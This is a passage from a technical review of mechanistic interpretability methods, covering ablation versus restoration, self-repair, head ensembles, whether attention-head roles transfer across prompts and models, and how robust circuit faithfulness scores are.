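When either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating one doesn't change the behaviour, because the other still works. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would miss both, while restoring one at a time would find both. When the behaviour needs both components, ablating one at a time would find both, but restoring one at a time would miss them.

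The reversal holds for any pair, not only for these extremes. If s(1,0) is the score with A active and B inactive, and so on, the definition gives:

```
ablation:     s(1,0) + s(0,1) − s(1,1) − s(0,0)
restoration:  s(1,1) + s(0,0) − s(1,0) − s(0,1)
```

In the idealised case, the interaction between components A and B measured by ablation is exactly the negative of the one measured by restoration. This is only a guide in a real model, because the rest of the network is usually intact during ablation but corrupted during restoration, and A and B may interact differently in the two settings. Still, researchers who report a "superadditive" effect, meaning a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, need to state which experiment they used. The superadditive instruction vectors that Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe come from restoration, which would suggest that the layers need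 each other, whereas the same result from ablation would suggest that the layers can replace each other.

The word "redundancy" causes similar confusion, because papers use it for both negative and positive interactions. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) ablated attention heads and influential MLP neurons in AlphaMed-8B, a medical model. The effect was 5.56 for the heads, 2.07 for the neurons and 5.82 for both together, which is less than the sum of 7.63. They call this negative interaction "redundancy", although they measured it only once. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) use the same word for a positive interaction, where ablating a group of heads changes answers that ablating any single head does not. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that, for two of three forms of sycophancy, ablating ten heads together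 had 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum of their separate effects. The paper takes this as a sign of dependencies between heads, but in the toy circuits, a positive interaction under ablation comes from components that can replace each other.

A negative interaction under ablation shows only that the damage overlaps, which can happen because both components are needed, because they feed the same later component, or because the first ablation has already destroyed most of the behaviour. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that classifies sprays of particles in physics experiments. Ablating two similar heads separately caused drops that add up to 2.24, an average of 1.12 each, but ablating both caused a drop of only 0.73. For at least one of the heads, then, removing the other as well undid some of the damage. The paper calls the pair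 redundant, but if either head could do the other's job, removing just one should have caused little damage. The two heads may instead balance each other, so that either one alone distorts the result.

When more than two components produce a behaviour together, ablating or restoring them one at a time can miss all of them. Suppose a behaviour occurs whenever at least six of ten neurons are active. Ablating one leaves nine active, and restoring one after ablating all ten leaves only one active, so neither changes the behaviour. Yet ablating or restoring all ten has the maximum effect. Sun and colleagues' early neurons for instruction following may work like this, since ablating a group of them made compliance collapse although no single neuron accounted for it.

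### Self-repair

A positive interaction under ablation can arise either because both components are always active or because one becomes active only when the other is missing. The second case is a form of self-repair, in which later parts of the model partly make up for an ablated component. For example, when researchers ablate the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads, called backup heads, take over.

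We can estimate self-repair by comparing what a head adds to the output directly with what the model loses without it:

```
self-repair = direct contribution − observed drop after ablation
```

If a head directly adds 3 to a logit difference but ablating it lowers the difference by only 1, the rest of the model has made up for the other 2. To check this, researchers can repeat the ablation while holding all later components at their original outputs, which should make the drop about 3. If the head also raises the difference through later components, ablating it removes that contribution too, so the true repair may be more than 2.

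In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated an attention layer, other layers compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found this kind of compensation, also called self-repair, in several families of models when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied considerably between prompts and sometimes overcompensated.

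Besides backup heads, the rescaling before the final comparison can also make an ablation lower a score by less than expected. Suppose the contributions to a score add up to 20 and the divisor is 10, which gives a score of 2. Ablating a head that contributes 4 would lower the score to 1.6 if the divisor stayed the same. But the ablation may also shrink the final vector, which reduces the divisor. If the divisor falls to 9, the score is 1.78. The score drops by only about half as much, which looks like repair even though no other component has taken over the head's work.

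A third cause is that later neurons often remove part of what earlier components add. If a head adds 3 and a later neuron removes 1 in response, ablating the head also stops that removal, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3, and the formula gives a repair of 1.

If a backup head takes over, the ablation makes the original head look less important than it is in normal use. But if a later neuron was already cancelling part of the head's output, the drop of 2 is a fair measure of the head's net effect, and the direct contribution of 3 overstates it.

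Researchers can look for backups by ablating components one after another and retesting the rest each time. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a study that did this with a small transformer with 48 heads. The researchers first ablated each head on its own and found 17 that mattered substantially. They then removed the least important heads one at a time and retested the others after each removal, so that a head could rise in the ranking once its substitute was gone. This method takes many more runs than a single round of ablations, and its results depend on the order of removal.

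Restoring a head on its own can provide evidence against self-repair as the reason for its small effect under ablation. Frank's gate head for refusal in Qwen3-8B accounted for about 1.1% of the gap between sensitive and innocuous prompts under ablation. If backups were hiding its importance, restoring the gate alone should have produced a much larger effect, as in the toy circuit where either component is enough. It produced only 0.3%, so many components must contribute to the gap, whether or not some of them can replace the gate.

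### Answers that no single head can change

Lietzow and colleagues compared single and group ablations answer by answer, in models that read images as well as text. They showed the models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. To answer "red", a model has to use general knowledge instead of the picture. They used patching to identify a small share of heads that support this answer, then set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token.

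In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 of these heads changed 145 of 212 answers from the usual colour to the one in the picture. For 124 of those 145 answers (85.5%), removing any one head alone was not enough to cause the change. Removing the strongest head alone changed only 9.4% of the 212 answers. The heads do not seem essential in general, because removing them all changed only 2.4% of answers when the question was about the colour in the picture.

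Simple addition could produce the 85.5% even without backup heads. The answer changes only when the score of "blue" overtakes the score of "red". Suppose "red" leads by 4 and each of five heads contributes 1 to this lead. Removing one head leaves "red" ahead by 3, so the answer stays the same, but removing all five puts "blue" ahead by 1. No single head can change the answer, even though the heads' effects on the lead add up with no interaction. Consistent with this, Lietzow and colleagues also found that removing a single head usually left the answer unchanged but still reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The 85.5% is good evidence that many heads contribute to the answer. Testing whether they also compensate for each other would require comparing the drop in the lead when all the heads are removed together with the sum of the drops when each is removed alone.

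How widely the effect is spread across heads also differs between models. In PaliGemma 3B, removing single heads reproduced all but 35.3% of the changes caused by removing the whole group, and removing just one of the eight heads changed 58.7% of all answers. Testing one head at a time would have shown a clear effect in PaliGemma and very little in Qwen-VL, although both models depend on a small group of heads for the same task.

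### Adding components in order of importance

Researchers cannot test every possible group of components. The 784 heads of Qwen-VL 7B alone form more than 300,000 pairs and about 80 million sets of three, so researchers need a shortcut for choosing which components to test together.

The simplest method is to rank components by their separate effects and intervene on the top one, the top two and so on, until the behaviour stops changing much. Wang and colleagues arrived at their 35 components in this way. Shreyas and colleagues did the same with MLP neurons in six medical models. They did not remove the neurons but levelled their output vectors, keeping the sign of each entry and replacing its size with the average. They then measured how far the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong one fell:

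| Model | Top neuron | Top 8 | Top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed-8B | 0.76 | 1.68 | 3.20 |
| MedGemma | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.69 |

The AlphaMed figures are consistent with effects that add up, with each neuron weaker than the one before. The MedGemma figures are harder to explain this way. The top neuron alone lowered the lead by 0.036, so if effects added up, 32 neurons of at most that strength would lower it by no more than 1.15. The actual drop was 1.69, which suggests that the neurons partly compensate for each other when only one is damaged. However, Shreyas and colleagues ranked the neurons on different questions, so some of the others may have had a larger effect than the top one on these questions.

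This method can miss important components because it ranks them by ablating one at a time. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, ablating one leaves the other to produce it, so both rank at the bottom and the curve may level off before they are added. The ranking can also hide overlap, because the second component on the list may add nothing once the first is in the group.

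### Learned gates

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, use training to select the whole group of heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and train the gates while keeping the model's weights fixed. They first train the gates so that the model predicts the right text as well as possible. They then continue training in two versions, one with a slight pressure to open every gate and the other with a slight pressure to close every gate.

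If a head's gate stays open even when the fitting pushes it to close, the head helps with the task. If the gate stays closed even when pushed to open, the head interferes. If the gate moves whichever way it is pushed, the head makes little difference. The method needs no pairs of matching prompts, and fitting the gates takes only minutes, even for models with billions of weights.

Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each task, with different random seeds, in four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion weights. These are the results for the instruction-tuned one, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct:

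| Task | Heads that helped in all 10 runs | Heads that helped in at least one | Heads that interfered in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7% | 72.8% | 56.1% |
| Common sense | 3.0% | 68.2% | 55.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3% | 74.4% | 47.2% |

Almost no head was indispensable for the syntax task, but nearly three-quarters were useful in at least one run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several small sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for the task. The last two columns add up to more than 100% in every row, so at least 22–29% of the heads helped in one run and interfered in another. Whether a head is useful evidently depends on which other heads are active.

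The sets overlap more than random ones would, but they are far from identical. Across the four models, about 26% of heads helped with syntax in a given run, and 68–73% helped in at least one of the ten runs. That share would be about 26% if every run had found the same set, and about 95% if every run had picked its heads at random. Some of the variation may come from the training of the gates, since different runs may not reach equally good solutions. For mathematics, about half of the heads helped in a given run, and 18–38% did so in every run, so the sets can differ less than those for syntax.

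Nam and colleagues compared their gates with the heads that patching identifies as carrying a task vector. These heads generally had high gate scores, but the comparison used each head's highest score over ten runs, because a head could be essential in one set of heads sufficient for the task and absent from another. A list of the "top 20 heads" may therefore describe only one of the ways the model can do the task.

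A variant of the method trains the gates to impair performance on one version of a task while preserving it on another. Nam and colleagues used it to separate following a written instruction from inferring the task from examples. They trained the gates on five simple tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the gates were trained to preserve performance with examples and impair it with instructions, accuracy on turning singulars into plurals fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with an instruction. Training the gates to do the reverse gave a less clean separation, since accuracy with instructions, which should have been preserved, fell to 21%.

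The results are consistent with Davidson and colleagues' finding that instructions and examples mostly rely on different heads. But gates trained to separate two abilities show only that a separation is possible. If an unmodified model has several sets of heads that are each sufficient, both kinds of prompt might still use many of the same heads.

### Heads that are active together

Clustering starts by observing heads instead of intervening on them. It assumes that heads that work together tend to be active on the same inputs. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether groups found this way matter. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight as a measure of how focused the head was, and marked the head as "on" if this weight was above its own median. A statistical model then estimated which pairs of heads tend to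 be on together after accounting for all the other heads, and a clustering algorithm sorted the heads into groups.

Xu then ablated one promising group per experiment and compared the damage with that from five random groups of the same size. The measure is the loss, which rises when the model predicts the next token less well:

| Model and text | Heads ablated | Change in loss | Average change with random heads |
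|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated patterns | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, repeated patterns | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, one type of ordinary text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

The last row covers OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Clustering found groups of heads on repeated patterns, but found none on ordinary text until Xu sorted the texts by the blocks they used. It then found a group on one type of text, with a statistical signal clearly stronger than chance. But ablating this group improved the model's predictions, and did so even more on the other types of text. Heads can therefore be active together, perhaps because they respond to the same earlier signal, without helping the output.

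The four positive results are weaker than they look. On the repeated patterns, OLMo predicted the right token only 1% of the time before any ablation, so there was hardly any ability to remove. On ordinary text, the groups came from the first few layers, while the random heads could come from anywhere. Ablating early heads disturbs every later layer, which could explain much of the difference. A fairer control would draw the random heads from the same layers, as Xu did for the repeated patterns.

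Controls also become less useful as groups grow. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), a group of connected heads in Pythia 2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the same layers don't have enough other heads to form a separate control set of equal size. The control set shared 222 heads with the group, and removing the control set destroyed 90.5% of the ability under study.

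Xu suggests that later parts of Pythia repair some of the damage on ordinary text, because the right token's score fell by 3 points while the loss hardly rose. But lowering every token's score by 3 would leave all probabilities unchanged, so a general shift could produce the same pattern. Some damage was real, since accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%. To show self-repair, Xu would need to check whether later components changed their outputs in a way that restores the right token.

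### From ensembles to circuits

Nam and colleagues and Xu both call their groups circuits, but neither method shows which heads feed into which. *Forbidden Facts* doesn't show this for its 35 components either, because Wang and colleagues tested only their direct contributions to the output. All of these groups are ensembles, and showing that one is a circuit would require tracing the connections between its members with path patching or a similar method.

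Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) had earlier used the word in another sense, describing the MLP layers of OPT, a family of base models, as "ensemble-like" in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. In the largest model, with 66 billion weights, they found 5,351 neurons that respond only to particular tokens, usually variants of one word. Each layer had such neurons for at most about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together covered more than 10,000, because each new layer mostly dealt with different tokens. The neurons thus divide up the vocabulary and need not interact. Averaging over many prompts could make this look like a joint effect, since even a neuron that is decisive for one word would look weak. Comparing individual answers, as Lietzow and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

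A circuit can also record how the inputs to a component combine. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort connections into three kinds, according to whether a component needs all of its inputs, needs only one of them or adds them up. They search for a circuit twice, once with ablation and once with restoration, and compare the results:

| How the inputs combine | Ablation search | Restoration search |
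|---|---|---|
| All are needed | Finds all of them | Misses some or all |
| Any one is enough | Misses some or all | Finds all of them |
| They add up | Finds all of them | Finds all of them |

If only the ablation search finds a connection, the component probably needs it together with others. If only the restoration search finds it, another connection can probably substitute for it. Gradient-based searches do worst with substitutes, because a small change to one input makes no difference while another has the same effect. By comparing the ablation and restoration searches, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that interchangeable connections usually serve the same function, while connections that are needed together often serve different functions.

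The method depends on the two searches being equally strict. If one keeps more connections than the other, some connections whose effects merely add up will appear in only one of the results and be put in the wrong category. A search that tests one connection at a time would also not reliably find inputs like the ten neurons of which any six are enough.

The distinction matters because most circuit searches rely on ablation and try to keep the circuit small. If either of two connections is enough, a search can drop one without making the circuit less faithful. A second run may drop the other instead, producing a different circuit for the same behaviour in the same model.

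## Does a component keep its role on other prompts, tasks and models?

If two searches of one model can produce different circuits for the same behaviour, a list of heads describes only one experiment. Yet researchers give heads general names, such as "retrieval head" or "name mover". Each name is a prediction that the head will do the same job on untested prompts, and sometimes that other models have similar heads.

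### What the label "retrieval head" predicts

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" for attention heads that copy information from a long text into the answer. To find these heads, researchers hide one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated document and ask the model to repeat it. Qwen's chat version used the same retrieval heads as its base model.

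Lin, Li and colleagues (*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, 2026) checked whether the same heads copy at every token. They counted a head as retrieving if it attended most to a token in the needle and the model then wrote that token. In Llama 3.1 8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads retrieved at least once, but on average only about 13 did so at each step. They also compared the heads active at each step with a fixed list of the 20 heads that retrieve most often. The similarity between the two sets (the number of heads in both divided by the number in either) averaged 0.35, and ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models.

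They conclude that a fixed list misses much of the retrieval, but by their own figures it misses less than that suggests. With 13 active heads and 20 on the list, the similarity can't exceed about 0.65, and a value of 0.35 means that 8 or 9 of the 13 were on the list. When they extended the list to 100 heads, the similarity was 0.12 out of a possible 0.13 or so, so nearly all the active heads must have been on it. The label identifies a pool of heads fairly well, but it does not predict which of them will retrieve the next token.

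A good test of the role assigned to a head uses prompts, tasks or models other than those used to choose the head. A stricter test copies the head's output into a different prompt and checks whether it has the same effect there.

### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied the stricter test to instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The role in question was selecting the computation, for example making the model add rather than subtract. Quirke distinguishes four properties:

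- **Necessity:** ablating the head damages one kind of prompt more than the others.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read the kind of task from the head's output.
- **Repair:** after ablation, restoring the head's normal output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
- **Transfer:** copying the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt moves the answer towards the result of adding.

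Many heads had the first three properties, but none of those tested showed clean transfer. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired on the same prompt | Change in the other prompt's answer (log-probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | Layer 0, head 0 | 82% | +1.21 |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
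| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |

When Quirke copied the Qwen head's output from the source prompt, the source prompt's answer gained, but it gained even more, 1.34, in a control where the source prompt asked for the same computation as the target. The head evidently carries something about the source prompt in general, rather than the instruction to add.

Failure to transfer is weaker evidence that a head does not carry the operation. The subtraction prompt still contains an explicit instruction to subtract, which is available to every other head, so a real signal from one head might be too weak to change the answer. Quirke's positive control does not rule this out. Adding a known function vector raised success on comparison prompts from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite.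 The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

The experiment shows that necessity, decodability and repair together do not justify a name like "addition head". Testing ablation on a wider range of prompts is sometimes enough to rule out such a name. In Qwen, ablating the arithmetic heads spoiled 9.2% of exact answers in arithmetic, but up to 10% on control prompts, mostly questions about times.

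### Function heads and concept heads

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared two kinds of head that could both be called "antonym heads". Function heads cause the model to produce antonyms. Concept heads have similar outputs for any antonym prompt, whatever its format.

They used seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. To find function heads, they used activation patching and averaged the effects over all formats. To find concept heads, they compared each head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts and measured how well the similarities matched whether the two prompts shared a concept. This table gives the number of heads that appear near the top of both rankings:

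| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The strongest heads of each kind are almost entirely different, but the top-100 lists still share about three to seven times as many heads as random lists would.

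Function heads and concept heads have different effects when their outputs are used for steering. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonym pairs with English–French translations and ended with "salty". Adding the function heads' output from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Their output from French antonym prompts instead promoted the beginnings of French words, and their output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept heads' output raised the probability of "sweet" in all three cases, by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively. However, it had little effect on prompts that did not already contain the task, so these heads seem to strengthen a task rather than start one.

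The function heads' importance carried over between formats better than their outputs did. When Opiełka and colleagues patched from one format into another, between one and four of the original top five function heads reappeared each time, but none of the top five concept heads did. The same heads can therefore drive a task in several formats while adding a different vector in each. The evidence for multiple choice is weak, because patches into that format changed the right answer's probability by at most 0.02.

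Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found more overlap in heads between prompts. They looked for heads whose outputs, read with the logit lens, include words that name the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for written instructions and for examples. Davidson and colleagues had found only 4 of 20 in common, but they chose heads by their effect on the answer rather than by the words in their outputs. Yang, Li and colleagues also used a lenient rule, counting a head if at least one of its top ten words matched the task on at least 10% of that task's prompts.

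These heads still affect behaviour. Patching in their average outputs from either kind of prompt had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task. But the words they promote change with the task. For example, head 25 of layer 16 promotes words like "cities" when the model has to name a capital and "companies" when it has to name a product's maker. "Head that names the current task" is therefore a better label for it than "capital-city head", because it covers both cases.

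### Other wordings of the same task

In an early test of how widely a component's assigned role holds, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight base model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*). They found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that together account for 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter. These include "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output.

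Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads recognise the "Nth item in a list", which should work for any labels. They patched the heads' attention between prompts in several altered formats:

- With different separators, or without the introductory sentence, the heads worked as before.
- With random letters in place of A, B, C and D, patching recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With numbers as labels, the heads did not seem to contribute, and Chinchilla itself did badly.

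The description of the heads' role was partly right. Their queries and keys pointed in similar directions for the new labels but were smaller, so the heads seem to use both general information about position and something specific to A, B, C and D.

More recent work finds that changing a prompt's wording can change the whole circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran EAP-IG separately on variants of the same task, such as Mary-and-John sentences with three people instead of two. Circuits from one variant often failed on another, but not for arithmetic. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also finds little overlap between circuits for different templates. It suggests that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

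Even when a head stays in the circuit, its mechanism can change. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced individual Mary-and-John prompts and found several families of circuits. In Gemma, some heads appeared in the circuits for two similar templates but carried almost unrelated signals, a difference that comparing lists of heads would have missed.

### Heads for eight cognitive functions

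In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to label heads by much broader functions: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantics, syntax, calculation, logic, inference and decision-making. They used GPT-4o to split reasoning problems into 3,402 smaller questions and assign one function to each, and had people check the labels. For six Llama, Qwen and Yi models, they then trained a probe to identify the function from the heads' outputs and ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the probe's answer.

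Masking the top heads for a function usually changed the models' answers much more than masking the same number of random heads. There were exceptions, especially in calculation. In Llama 3.2 3B, 80% of answers to calculation questions stayed about the same after masking the calculation heads, compared with 70% after masking random heads.

To check that the labels are specific, Ma and colleagues also masked retrieval heads on recall questions and the reverse. These are the percentages of answers that stayed about the same:

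| Heads masked | Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85 | 84 | 75 | 54 |
| Retrieval | 8 | 33 | 38 | 58 |
| Recall | 75 | 38 | 71 | 30 |

In Qwen, the heads' labels predict well what damage masking them does. In Llama, masking the retrieval heads changed slightly more answers to recall questions than masking the recall heads did, so "retrieval" is too narrow a name for those heads. The measure also compares the answers before and after masking, so any garbled answer counts as a lost function.

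Ma and colleagues describe the organisation of these heads as universal. Across the six models, a small share of heads matters for each function, and these heads tend to lie at similar depths. They identified the heads separately in each model and acknowledge that, in practice, a head may serve several functions or change function with context.

### The same algorithm with different heads

A head can change roles even within one model's pretraining. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia base models over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after 30 billion. The main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"), weakened near the end of training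 while a head in another layer took over its role.

Performance stayed stable through these changes, and so did the algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, from detecting the repeated name to writing the answer. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure what share of each step depends on the expected heads. The share was generally above 50% throughout training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the heads that carry it out change, but it comes from a single simple task and one family of models trained on the same data.

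Training the same design again also produces different heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, 2026) trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times with different random starting weights. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.7 in layer 5. The residual stream was more stable than the heads. Their largest model had only 124 million weights, but the result suggests caution about middle layers, where researchers have found many of the heads for refusal and sycophancy.

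Models from different developers vary more. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the Mary-and-John task in three base models that each use about a billion weights per token. Xu chose four types of head by where they attend and ablated each type. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before, and induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

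| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attending to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model, but the models look more alike if we also consider the logit difference. In OLMoE, ablating the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference in favour of the correct name from 3.95 to 0.95, so all three models use such heads.

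The result for name movers seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and related heads do most of the final step in Pythia models. The conflict is probably due in part to the studies selecting heads differently. Xu relied on attention patterns, which cannot distinguish heads that promote a name from heads that suppress it, while Tigges and colleagues also required each head to help the right answer.

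Functions therefore recur more reliably than particular heads, and the evidence from chat behaviours is similar. Frank's candidate gate heads for refusal are in different layers of different models, and Sun and colleagues found mostly different components for different instructions even within one model. Findings about particular heads carry over best between a base model and versions tuned from it. In an unrelated model, researchers have to search for the heads again, though an earlier result can suggest what kind to look for.

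### Does localisation depend on size or design?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than a model's size for how easily researchers can locate a behaviour. The experiments compare Pythia, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen 2.5, in which groups of heads share them. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage:

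| Model | Mary-and-John | Repeated patterns | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For facts in the smallest Qwen model, the paper also gives a count of eight.)

The gap between the families is large, but the counts are not directly comparable because ablating one shared head in Qwen disrupts all six or seven query heads that use it. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for both names and facts is in layer 0, which all later layers depend on. Ablating it may stop the model from processing the prompt properly, whatever the task. Venkatesh's control, ablating a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule this out. Ablating other heads in layer 0 and testing the model on ordinary text would be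 more informative.

The families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and Venkatesh gave them differently formatted factual questions. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of shared keys and values would require training matched models with and without sharing.

The effect of heads on some chat behaviours seems to depend on model size, even when the design stays the same. The sycophancy heads that Gupta and colleagues studied had less effect in the larger Qwen 2.5 model, and Frank found the same pattern for the strongest refusal heads.

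## Can a component-level explanation pass its tests and still be wrong?

A circuit that fails in other models may still correctly describe the model in which it was found. Researchers usually test this by measuring the circuit's faithfulness. A high score can mislead, because the score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model and because very different circuits can score equally well.

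### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the Mary-and-John task recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got some scores above 100% and some below 0%. A score below 0% means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

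Replacing the ablated outputs with outputs from another prompt instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised them. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as particular connections at particular positions, so ablating at that level is the closest test of their claim. When averages were used as the replacements, this test gave a median score well above 100%.

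Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose a circuit produces these logit differences on two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, which here gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Dividing first and then averaging gives 137.5%. The circuit scores 100% by the first method even though it doesn't match the model on either prompt. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit, and the scores varied widely from prompt to prompt.

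The choice of ablation also affects which components belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each token, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its heads needs to know each token's position. The connection that supplies the position seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with the value from another prompt, which leaves the positions unchanged, but essential when it is replaced with zeros, which destroys them. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-search methods that use values from another prompt, but they graded the results against an answer key that assumed zeros, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. With a matching answer key, all three could recover the circuit perfectly.

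The refusal circuit a study finds depends on which runs it compares. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, a 2026 study of refusal and sycophancy, compares a normal run on a harmful prompt with one where the refusal direction is projected out everywhere. A circuit found this way explains the difference between those two runs, which may not be how the model gets from a request to a refusal. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* therefore calls it a "reconstruction circuit".

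Researchers can also inflate a score by keeping connections they didn't select. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Some results hold up under different kinds of ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, where the examples in the prompt follow a rule like 1 + 1 = 3. Ablating the heads behind this behaviour made the model go back to ordinary addition, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, an average or an output chosen for each prompt.

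### Comparing a circuit with chance

A circuit's score is easier to interpret when compared with chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes statistical tests, including one for whether a circuit is more faithful than, for example, 90% of random circuits. This test is easy for a small circuit to pass because random circuits of that size hardly ever work, as in Prakash and colleagues' box-tracking task.

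*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more demanding comparison, in which researchers randomise the network's weights, run the same search again, and check how often it finds an explanation that fits equally well. This shows how much of the fit comes from the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that a circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts, although researchers seldom report its uncertainty.

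### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Neither comparison would show whether a different circuit explains the behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternatives in a network small enough to check exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as:

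```
(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)
```

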